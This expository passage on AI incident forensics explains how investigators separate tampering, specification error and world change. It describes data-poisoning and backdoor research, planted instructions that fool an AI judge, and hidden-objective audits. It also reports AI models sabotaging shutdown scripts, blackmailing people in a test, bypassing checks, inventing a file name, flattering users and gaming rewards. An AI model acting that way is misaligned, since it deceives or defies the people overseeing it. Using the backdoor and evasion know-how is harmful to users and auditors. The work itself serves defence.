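| Where interference can enter | Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
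|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare them with a signed copy, then measure any differences | The running model is not the approved one | Interference before anyone signed the copy |
| Code and instructions | Compare them line by line and match each change to an approval | Someone made a change outside the procedure | A harmful change that went through the procedure |
| Training data | Trace the harmful output back to examples | Certain examples probably contributed | Planted examples that the method missed |
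| Retrieved documents | Remove suspect documents and replay, then compare them with the originals | A document caused the harm and differs from its source | A doctored document that someone has since restored |
| Live inputs | Look for a beneficiary, clustering and fine tuning to one model | Someone probably designed the input | An attack that resembles ordinary use |
| Sensors | Compare the reading with an independent instrument | The reading was wrong, through attack or fault | Interference that affected both instruments |
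| Authorised staff | Compare the stated purpose of a change with its effect | The request was misleading | A hidden motive that left no record |

Most of these positive results could also come from an honest mistake, so the office still needs evidence of intent, such as a concealed purpose or a payment.

### Comparing files with signed copies

A developer can sign a model by calculating a hash for every file and signing the list of hashes with a secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for this in April 2025. An investigator calculates the hashes of the running files and checks them against the signed list. If they match, the files are the ones the developer signed, unless someone stole the key. If they don't, something has changed, but the reason may be routine, such as an engineer saving the weights in a different number format.

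Subtracting the approved weights from the running ones helps separate these cases. Converting weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes each number by at most about 0.4%. Heavier compression changes them more, so the investigator should apply any conversion the records mention to the approved weights and compare again. Differences that remain point to further training or direct editing. The investigator can then restore the approved numbers one group of layers at a time and replay the harmful conversations to see which layers affect the behavior. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such tests of a model's internals as indicators, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

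An attacker who controls a machine can make it report the hashes of clean files, so the investigator should copy the storage and calculate the hashes on another machine. The comparison also has to include the code around the model. Schneider and Breitinger describe an attacker who adds code that looks for a particular pattern in the input and sends all other input to the unaltered component, so the weights would still match the signed copy.

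The approved copy needs checking too. The bank can rebuild the code from its source files and see whether the result matches what it approved. It can also ask who requested each line of the approved instructions and why. Only the provider can compare the approved weights with earlier versions and its own training records.

### Access and change records

The office compares the list of changes with the list of approvals. A change that nobody approved needs an explanation, and so does an approval whose wording differs from what went live. In the bank's timeline, someone replaced the bridging-loan sheet at about 14:20 on March 18. The library's history shows which account made the change, and login records show the device and location. The product team can supply the sheet it meant to publish. If the two sheets differ and the login came from a device that the account's owner has never used,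 the office has good reason to suspect an intruder.

A log shows which account made a change, but someone other than the account's owner may have been using it, and administrators can often edit logs. If every change has an approval, the office has ruled out only changes that bypassed the approval procedure.

Changes by authorised staff need a different test. The office can replay the same enquiries with and without a change and compare the measured effect with the purpose stated in the change request. If the "routine wording update" of April 11 raised the rate of harmful advice from 18% to 30%, its author would have to explain why a routine update had that effect. A large effect alone could be an honest mistake, but together with a misleading description and an undisclosed commission it makes a strong case for tampering.

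### Tracing harm back to training data

When the suspected tampering happened during training, the investigator has to find which of perhaps millions of examples produced the behaviour. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of tracing for neural networks. The method requires the model, all its training data and one input that the model got wrong.

1. Group the training examples by the effect each has on the model's parameters.
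2. Make the model "unlearn" one group, which approximates retraining without it.
3. Check the wrong answer again. If the model is now at least as confident in it, the group is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
4. Regroup what is left and repeat until only the responsible examples remain.

In one image-recognition test, judging by the reported averages, the poisoned model gave the wrong label a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a group of clean examples raised this to about 98%, while unlearning the poisoned group cut it to about 0.1%. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Attackers who disguised their examples mostly made their attacks less effective. In one test, disguise cut an attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the method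 still found 96.7% of the poisoned examples.

The same procedure can help tell poisoning from ordinary error. If no group can be set aside as innocent in the first round, Shan and colleagues conclude that the mistake had a cause other than poisoning. They tested this rule on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had altered after training, and it produced no false reports of poisoning.

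Poisoned examples can be a tiny part of a language model's training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, yet the number of documents needed was roughly the same. Nobody knows whether this holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

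The finding makes spot checks of training data nearly useless. If 250 of the 500 million documents in a training set are planted, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 95% chance of containing none of them. An investigator has to start from the harmful output and work backwards instead.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that complete programmers' code. Its tool, CodeTracer, uses a separate language model to describe the flaw in a harmful completion. It then retrieves the 500 training files most similar to the flawed code and uses the same model to check each one for that flaw. In the main tests, the fine-tuning data held 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the method from *Poison Forensics*, which was built for classifiers, missed 17% to 89%.

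In one test, CodeTracer flagged only 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. But because only 20 files were poisoned, about two of every three flagged files were clean. Some programmers write insecure code by accident, and finding a flaw doesn't show whether someone put it there on purpose, so it would be unfair to accuse everyone who contributed a flagged file. Removing the flagged files and retraining would still be a sensible repair, and in the tests it cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less.

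Tracing works best when the harm resembles the data that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on a mixture of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 clean ones, then traced harmful answers back to the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied a harder case called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code begins to give harmful answers about subjects unrelated to programming.

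One study scored each training example by comparing the change it would make to the model with the change that the harmful answers would make. It then measured how often a random piece of insecure code scored higher than a random piece of secure code. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 86.5% for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Scores as weak as Qwen's can guide a search through thousands of examples, but they are poor evidence about any single one.

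Reddy and colleagues also found that innocent data can weaken a model's safeguards. When they removed the 20% of a public training set that their method linked most closely to unsafe answers, models trained on the rest were harder to attack. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems. An investigator who traces harm to a batch of examples has therefore found a likely contributor, but still has to find out where the batch came from and whether anyone planted it.

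Tracing a failure to its source depends on records of the data's origin, which an attacker may try to exploit. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag", in which someone designs a failure so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. Gao and colleagues say that fabricated reports could also cause their tool to produce wrong results. Both groups want a person to review the result.

### Tracing a doctored document

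Retrieved documents are easier to test than training data, because an investigator can remove one and replay the question. But in a library of millions, it is hard to know which one to remove. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), presented as the first work on this task, introduces RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. It retrieves documents in batches and asks a language model which are poisoned.

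*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could fool the model that judges the documents. For one attack, RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned documents on one set of questions and 87% on another, because instructions inside the documents misled the model. The same could happen to any investigator who has an AI system read the evidence.

Their own tool, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It ranks the library by similarity to the question and gives the system five documents at a time, until enough batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each document it has tried on three things:

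- how close the document is to the question in the search system's own measure;
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the document;
- how likely the document makes the wrong answer.

Finally, it averages the scores, splits the documents into high and low groups, and flags the high group. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean documents and missed under 1% of poisoned ones across nine attacks and five question sets. ContextCite, the sentence-removal method from the previous section, missed 24 to 36% of poisoned documents on one of those sets.

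RAGOrigin always makes two groups, so it would flag something even in a clean library. Zhang, Xin and colleagues designed it for incidents where poisoning has already happened. At the bank, an outdated sheet could score as high as a doctored one, since both would be close to the question and produce the wrong recommendation. Comparing the flagged sheet with the product team's original would show whether it was doctored or outdated.

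### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Tracing begins with a harmful output. Someone who inspects a model before it has misbehaved has no such lead, and may be unable to find a backdoor at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations in which the attacker trains the model. In both, "undetectable" means that no efficient test can find the backdoor, where an efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

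The first result applies to any model when the inspector can only try inputs and read outputs. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a hidden digital signature, which only the attacker can produce. To find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online banking also relies on. The result does not apply to an inspector who can open the model and see the part that checks signatures.

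The second result applies even when inspectors have everything, including the weights and training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers one family of simple models that learn from randomly chosen features. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way.

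Neither result covers an outsider who can only plant documents in somebody else's training data, since that attacker doesn't control the training. Other evidence, such as emails, payments or records of how someone chose the random numbers, could also still expose an attacker. After an incident, the investigator may have an input that set off the backdoor, unlike the inspector in the theorem. If a clean copy of the model exists, running that input on both the clean copy and the suspect model would reveal the difference.

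A developer therefore can't rely on a clean scan to certify a model from an untrusted supplier. However, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answers follow a simple linear rule, such as a price that rises in proportion to weight. To price a 7 kg parcel, the developer can ask the model for the price of 7 kg plus a random weight, ask for the price of the random weight alone, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives the original input, so a trigger hidden in that input can't activate the backdoor.

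The proofs require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, such as a linear or polynomial rule. Good advice on business loans has no such structure, so the bank can't use the method. The method also would not help an investigator much, because it repairs the output without revealing whether there was a backdoor or who planted it.

### Telling hostile inputs from odd ones

Even if no one has altered the weights, instructions or documents, someone may have attacked the system through its inputs. Real customers also send strange messages, and most of them mean no harm. The following signs suggest an attack, but none is conclusive.

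**Someone gains from the error.** A broker who earns commission on the bridging loan has a motive to tamper. Random mistakes should sometimes favour cheap loans, so errors that always favour one party need an explanation. They are weaker evidence of tampering when the system's objective favours the same party, as a badly chosen sales target would. Tampering is still possible when nobody visibly gains, because the culprit may be a vandal.

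**The harm clusters by account or time.** Suppose one broker introduced 5% of the bank's customers. By chance, about 7 of the 140 harmful conversations would involve that broker's customers, so 45 would be striking. But the broker might specialise in businesses that need unusual loans. The office should compare the broker's customers with similar ones from other brokers, and check whether the same phrases recur in the messages from the broker's customers.

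**The input works on only one model.** An attacker may adjust an input by trial and error until it fools a particular model. Such an input often stops working after a small change or on a different model. A naturally confusing message, such as one that mixes monthly and annual figures, will probably confuse several models, even after light rewording. The test can miss tampering, because some tuned inputs work on many models and hidden instructions in plain language usually survive rewording.

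Strange wording alone is a poor sign of tampering. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a filter that flags text a language model rates as less probable than any of 1,000 ordinary documents. On one set of questions, the filter missed every poisoned document in all nine attacks because the attackers' text read normally enough to pass.

### Sensors and Stuxnet

When a system takes its inputs from instruments, an attacker can interfere with the instrument or with what it measures. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the examples of altered sensor data in a self-driving car and tape on a speed-limit sign. The tape doesn't affect how the camera works, so testing the camera would reveal no fault, and investigators have to examine the sign as well.

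An attack can look like an ordinary breakdown, as it did with Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. It also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the control program. The centrifuges were an unreliable design that often broke, so the plant's staff could easily have blamed wear or poor parts. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers chose slow damage because a sudden collapse would have given them away.

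A simple vibration sensor not connected to the control system could have revealed the false readings. The bank's nearest equivalent to a sensor is the feed that supplies interest rates to the assistant's calculator. The office can compare the stored rates with those on the central bank's website. A mismatch would show that the assistant used wrong rates, and the office would then look for an intruder or a fault in the feed.

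### The two Grok incidents of 2025

In May and July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive material on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change in the first case and its own instructions in the second. Its public statements show how much outsiders could check in each case.

In the May incident, Grok brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the company, the change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated internal policy and bypassed the review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

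Outsiders could see the replies and their timing. A fault that appears suddenly, concerns a single topic and disappears within about a day fits a changed instruction much better than a newly trained model. That supports xAI's claim that someone changed an instruction, but the claim that the change was unauthorised rests on the company's word. xAI did not name the person or publish the edit history, the login records or the request that should have gone to a reviewer. Outsiders therefore could not distinguish an employee acting alone from a manager's order that the company later disowned.

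Someone who makes an unauthorised edit may still mean well. In February 2025, Grok was instructed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change believing it would help. xAI gave no motive for the May edit, so the public evidence doesn't establish tampering as defined here, though tampering is the likely explanation if xAI's account is accurate.

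On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic material. Four days later, xAI said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. The update was active for 16 hours. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the instructions and testing the bot again. They identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With those lines in place, Grok tended to go along with extremist posts in a conversation.

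According to this account, nobody tampered with the system. The bot did roughly what the lines told it to do, so the lines were a specification error, and the update that restored them was an ordinary defect. Users who provoked the bot made matters worse.

The July explanation is easier to test, because xAI published the three lines. A researcher could add them to the instructions of a comparable Grok model, replay the public conversations and compare the rate of offensive replies with and without them. A large difference would support xAI's explanation. The test would be imperfect, because outsiders didn't have the updated code and couldn't be sure they were using the same model. xAI also published no rates from its own ablations, so readers can't tell whether removing the lines ended the behaviour or only reduced it.

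The instructions on GitHub helped less than xAI's promise in May had suggested. They showed that the company had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and removed it on July 8. Many observers blamed this line, but xAI blamed three others. A published file can't prove which instructions a system was using, particularly when an update has pulled in old text from elsewhere. To verify this, outsiders would need the model version attestation described earlier.

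xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. It had a commercial reason to prefer that conclusion, having launched a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. The ablations as described can't support it. They show that the lines mattered for this model, and another model might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. To test the claim, xAI would have had to keep the instructions fixed and change the model.

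## Testing for specification error

To establish a specification error, the bank's risk office needs positive evidence that the assistant did what its makers asked for and that they asked for the wrong thing. Ruling out tampering is not enough. People also use "specification error" for several different faults, and a test that detects one can miss another.

### Four faults that look alike

The simplest fault is a reward or target that gives harmful behaviour a good score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, gives the example of a home robot that scores points for reducing visible clutter. The robot could score well by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

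Instructions can also be ambiguous or conflict with each other. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that invented a file name when it called a tool. Its instructions demanded a reply with "NO other text", which left it no way to point out that the file was missing. When the researchers removed that rule, the model said the file was missing.

In other cases the instructions are clear but omit a constraint that nobody thought to state. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating alarming behaviour by AI models, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool. It broke this rule when the tool was corrupted, but stopped doing so once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. Developers can often write a missing constraint into the reward as a penalty, so there is no sharp line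 between this fault and a bad reward. Even so, they only need to add the constraint, rather than replace the target as they would for a bad reward.

Finally, a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained beside a bot that knew the order, so following the bot meant visiting the spheres correctly. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points. Strictly, this is not a specification error, because the agent wasn't pursuing the objective it was given. Investigators still have to test for it, because it can look like a specification error from outside and correcting the reward would not fix it.

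| Fault | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reward or target | Score the harmful and the intended behaviour on the objective as written | The harmful behaviour scores at least as well |
| Ambiguous or conflicting instructions | Ask fresh copies of the model, and people, what the instructions require; then clarify them and replay | Readers disagree, and the harm falls once the wording is clear |
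| Missing constraint | Search everything the system received for the constraint; then add it and replay | Nobody had stated it, and the harm falls once somebody does |
| Wrong goal from a correct reward | Try a situation in which the two goals call for different actions | The system competently pursues the wrong goal and scores badly |

Asking fresh copies of a model what its instructions mean can rule out ambiguity as well as reveal it. The post on alarming behaviour describes a coding task for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. The model had to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a file, but existing errors in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. When the researchers asked it to judge the situation as an outsider, it never answered that the model should leave the errors alone, so it had probably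 not misread the task. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The post attributes the shortcuts to a tendency to avoid laborious work, which suggests that the cause was the model's training rather than the wording of the instructions.

### Scoring the harmful behaviour

The main test is whether the harmful behaviour scores well on the objective as written. It often needs only arithmetic.

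Suppose a software company trains an agent to handle support tickets. The agent earns 1 point for each ticket it closes and loses 1 point if the customer reopens the ticket within a week. Solving a problem takes 12 minutes. Closing a ticket with a polite message but no solution takes 2 minutes, and customers reopen 40% of these tickets.

| | Solve the problem | Close the ticket unsolved |
|---|---|---|
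| Tickets closed per hour | 5 | 30 |
| Tickets reopened | 0 | 12 |
| Score per ticket | 1 | 0.6 |
| Score per hour | 5 | 18 |
| Problems solved per hour | 5 | 0 |

Solving a ticket scores higher than closing it unsolved, so a designer who checked the reward one ticket at a time would have approved it. But if training used the total reward per hour, closing tickets unsolved earned more than three times as much. The investigator therefore has to score behaviour over the same length of time, and with the same weights, used in training.

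If the reward deducted k points for each reopened ticket, an hour of unsolved closures would score 30 − 12k, which drops below 5 once k exceeds about 2.1. An agent trained with a penalty of 3 should therefore learn to solve problems, while one trained with a penalty of 1.5 should go on closing tickets unsolved. If the penalty makes no difference, the reward was probably not the cause.

A good score shows that the reward favours the behaviour, but the investigator still has to show that training on the reward produced it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* demonstrates this step in a real language model. While OLMo 2 7B, an open model, was learning from pairs of better and worse answers, it began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire identified the responsible examples, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour.

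The bank's case is easier, because the suspect objective is a written instruction to recommend the loan with the lowest first-year cost. For each of the 36 harmful replays, the office can check whether the bridging loan had the lowest first-year cost of the products available to that customer. If it did in 34 of them, the assistant was following its instruction. If it did in only 10, the assistant was mostly breaking it, and the office should look for another cause.

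### When the reward was right

If a system has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, the scoring test gives the opposite result, because the harmful behaviour scores badly. A broken system also scores badly, so Shah and colleagues set three conditions for identifying a wrong goal. The system must behave well in training but badly in the new setting, visibly keep its abilities there, and perform some other non-trivial task almost perfectly. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure but gave no evidence of a wrong goal.

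To identify the goal, the investigator needs a situation in which the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes two hypothetical models that were both rewarded for collecting gold coins. One pursues gold coins and the other pursues anything made of gold. They behave identically until someone puts them where gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins.

The right fix is usually to change the training cases. In one of Shah and colleagues' simple games, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Another agent, trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes, switched to apples.

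*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise it badly. For example, a support agent might learn to close tickets without solving them because the reward favours it, and also to treat every message as a ticket because every message in training was one. Correcting the reward would fix only the first problem.

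### Clean copies and earlier versions

To help separate a specification error from tampering, the office can set up a clean copy of the assistant from signed files, with documents from their original sources, and give it ordinary enquiries. The harm should continue if it comes from a bad objective and stop if it comes from a doctored sheet or a hostile message. The effects of poisoned training data, another form of tampering, would also remain in the clean copy.

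The other comparison uses earlier versions of the model. If every version trained on a certain reward does harm and no version from before that reward does, the reward is a likely cause. Harm that appeared before the reward was introduced must have had some other cause. Successive versions usually differ in many ways, so comparing only two of them proves little.

Clarifying an instruction is cheaper than either comparison, but the result is easier to misread.

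### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, reported that some models disabled a shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed not to. The models were solving a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged the shutdown.

One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Another was that the instructions conflicted, because the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. To compare the two explanations, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

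| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

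The clarified instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs.

The 7% figure overstates how badly the model originally behaved. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a model that saved its work first failed. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The clarified wording also changed two things at once. It set the order of precedence, and it told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped altogether, apparently believing this was how to accept the shutdown.

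The last row is the best evidence against a general survival drive. A firm order might override such a drive, so the rise to 100% after the rewording fits either explanation. In the last row, the instructions had their original wording, but the shutdown came after the task and no longer conflicted with it. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist, and Gemini never did. The results can't exclude a narrower tendency to avoid shutdown when it would interrupt a task. Critics of the study argued that this tendency was the real worry, since almost any task gives an agent a reason to avoid being interrupted.

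A member of Palisade replied that the two sides largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and also attributed the resistance mainly to something like a drive to complete tasks. But its own tests with the same precedence instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's other clarified wordings worked less well than their own. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a version of the test with a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

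The reply also argued more broadly that a determined researcher can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of why the behaviour occurred. The same is true of finding a prompt that produces a behaviour. Palisade conceded in its December 2025 appeal for funds that most current research of this kind produces only "existence proofs".

The shutdown study is one of ten cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* where a closer look at alarming behaviour suggested a more ordinary cause. These cases are a good reason to test the instructions early, but they are weaker evidence that the methods would detect a model that was really acting against its users, because none of the ten involved one. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper that investigates six such behaviours, found no sign that Kimi believed it was defying its user when it took shortcuts,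 but reports that confounding factors limit confidence in that finding.

### Searching for a hidden objective

If nobody can name the system's objective, the investigator has to work it out before running these tests. In 2025, Marks and colleagues studied whether this is possible. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams then tried to identify the objective without being told what it was.

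*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. The developer's staff could therefore repeat the successful search, but the bank could not.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test out of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%, higher than any tool that read the model's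 internals. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better.

Narrow objectives are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Five ways of questioning the models detected nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Even with the name, no method detected the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts. Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated random samples of 100 training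 conversations picked out planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it also raised more false alarms at that level. A sample of 100 should then contain about three planted conversations, but it would almost certainly contain none if they were as rare as in the backdoor experiment described earlier.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no harmful objective. An investigator after an incident has an advantage over these auditors, because they start with at least one example of the harm and the conversation that produced it. But finding an objective doesn't show where it came from. A preference for one lender's loans could come from a carelessly designed reward or from a bribed engineer, and the investigator needs the tests for tampering to tell which.

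### GPT-4o's flattery

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering is a good case for these tests because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on May 2 and described the training and testing. Willison (2025), a programmer who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

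The update included changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the ratings may have been a sensible measure, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI may have given them too much weight.

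OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, and those users seemed to like the model. Thumbs-up ratings were among the measures in these tests, and the new reward used them too, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

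Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

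It is well established that the update caused the increase in flattery, because the increase began when the update arrived and the earlier version gave more balanced answers. The most likely kind of cause is a specification error, because the behavior went against OpenAI's published guidelines, which already discouraged sycophancy, and neither account suggests interference. The role of the ratings is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and the rollback could not isolate the effect of the ratings because it removed every change at once. To isolate it, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with every change except the ratings and measure the flattery again. Neither account reports such a test.

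### Can the category explain everything?

With hindsight, almost any failure can look like a specification error. If the bank's software mistakes a monthly rate for an annual one, someone can say the specification should have required a check of the units, and if a broker falsifies a product sheet, they can say it should have required authentic documents. Nobody can work out what to repair from a category that covers both cases.

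Learning systems make the problem worse. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour in training. An investigator free to choose among them after an incident can usually find an objective that the system appears to have followed.

An investigator who reports a specification error should therefore name the clause or reward term at fault and show that changing it changes the behaviour. The investigator can do this in four steps.

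1. Quote the clause or reward term, or write out the missing constraint, before running the test.
2. Show what people intended, from a document older than the incident.
3. Change only that item, and compare the rate of harm with the rate in unedited replays.
4. Make sure that the change states the general intention and does not simply forbid the harm.

The last step matters because a blunt prohibition can stop the behavior whatever caused it. If the bank adds "never recommend the bridging loan", the harmful recommendations will probably stop even if a doctored sheet caused them. An instruction to compare total costs is a better test, though it can't rule out a doctored sheet either. The shutdown study's precedence instruction has the same weakness as the ban, so the version with the original wording is stronger evidence.

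For written instructions, such tests are now cheap. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI investigator test 5 to 15 edits for each unexpected behaviour, with 30 responses to each version, at a cost of about $1 to $2. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. The bank could not use those thresholds, because its assistant gave harmful advice only 18% of the time before any edits. It should decide in advance how large a fall would count as a change.

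A clause may also explain only part of the harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. One clause in the instructions told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that clause cut the rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%. The clause clearly contributed, but the remaining 18% needs another explanation.

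The rule can also wrongly clear an instruction if a second cause hides its effect or, according to the post, if the edit leaves part of the suspected cause in place. An investigator who finds no effect should therefore record the specification error as unconfirmed and try a different kind of evidence, such as the scoring test.

Reward terms are harder to test than instructions because testing them requires retraining the model. The developer can use less compute by retraining a smaller model or repeating only the last stage of training, although the result may not carry over to the full system. The bank and its customers can't retrain the model at all, but they can show that the harmful advice would score well on a reward the developer has disclosed, and ask the developer to run the decisive test.

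## Testing for a change in the world

Interest rates moved on March 20, four days before the earliest harmful recommendation in the bank's timeline, so a change in the world is an obvious possible cause. Because conditions change all the time, mostly without harming anyone, the risk office has to show that conditions moved away from those the bank had tested, that the assistant had not changed since it was approved, and that the change in conditions led to the harmful advice.

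### Kinds of shift

Statisticians describe these changes in terms of inputs, X, and right answers, Y. At the bank, X is what a customer says about their business and Y is the loan that suits it best.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of cases (covariate shift) | How often each kind of input occurs | The right answer for a given input | A bank that mostly served shops attracts builders, whose irregular income the assistant handles badly |
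| New base rates (label shift) | How common each right answer is | What cases with that answer look like | In an epidemic more patients have flu, but flu has the same symptoms as before |
| Changed relation (concept drift) | The right answer for a given input | Often the inputs themselves | After interest rates move, the same builder asking for the same sum should take a different loan |

A change in base rates can make a model less accurate even when each illness looks the same as before. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients with flu have a fever, as do 20% of its other patients. If 5% of all patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 17% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share to 30%, the chance rises to 63%. A model tuned before the epidemic would miss many cases. The relation between fever and diagnosis in the clinic's data has changed too, so it may be impossible to tell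 from the figures alone which kind of shift occurred. Knowing that flu causes fever, and not the reverse, helps to identify it.

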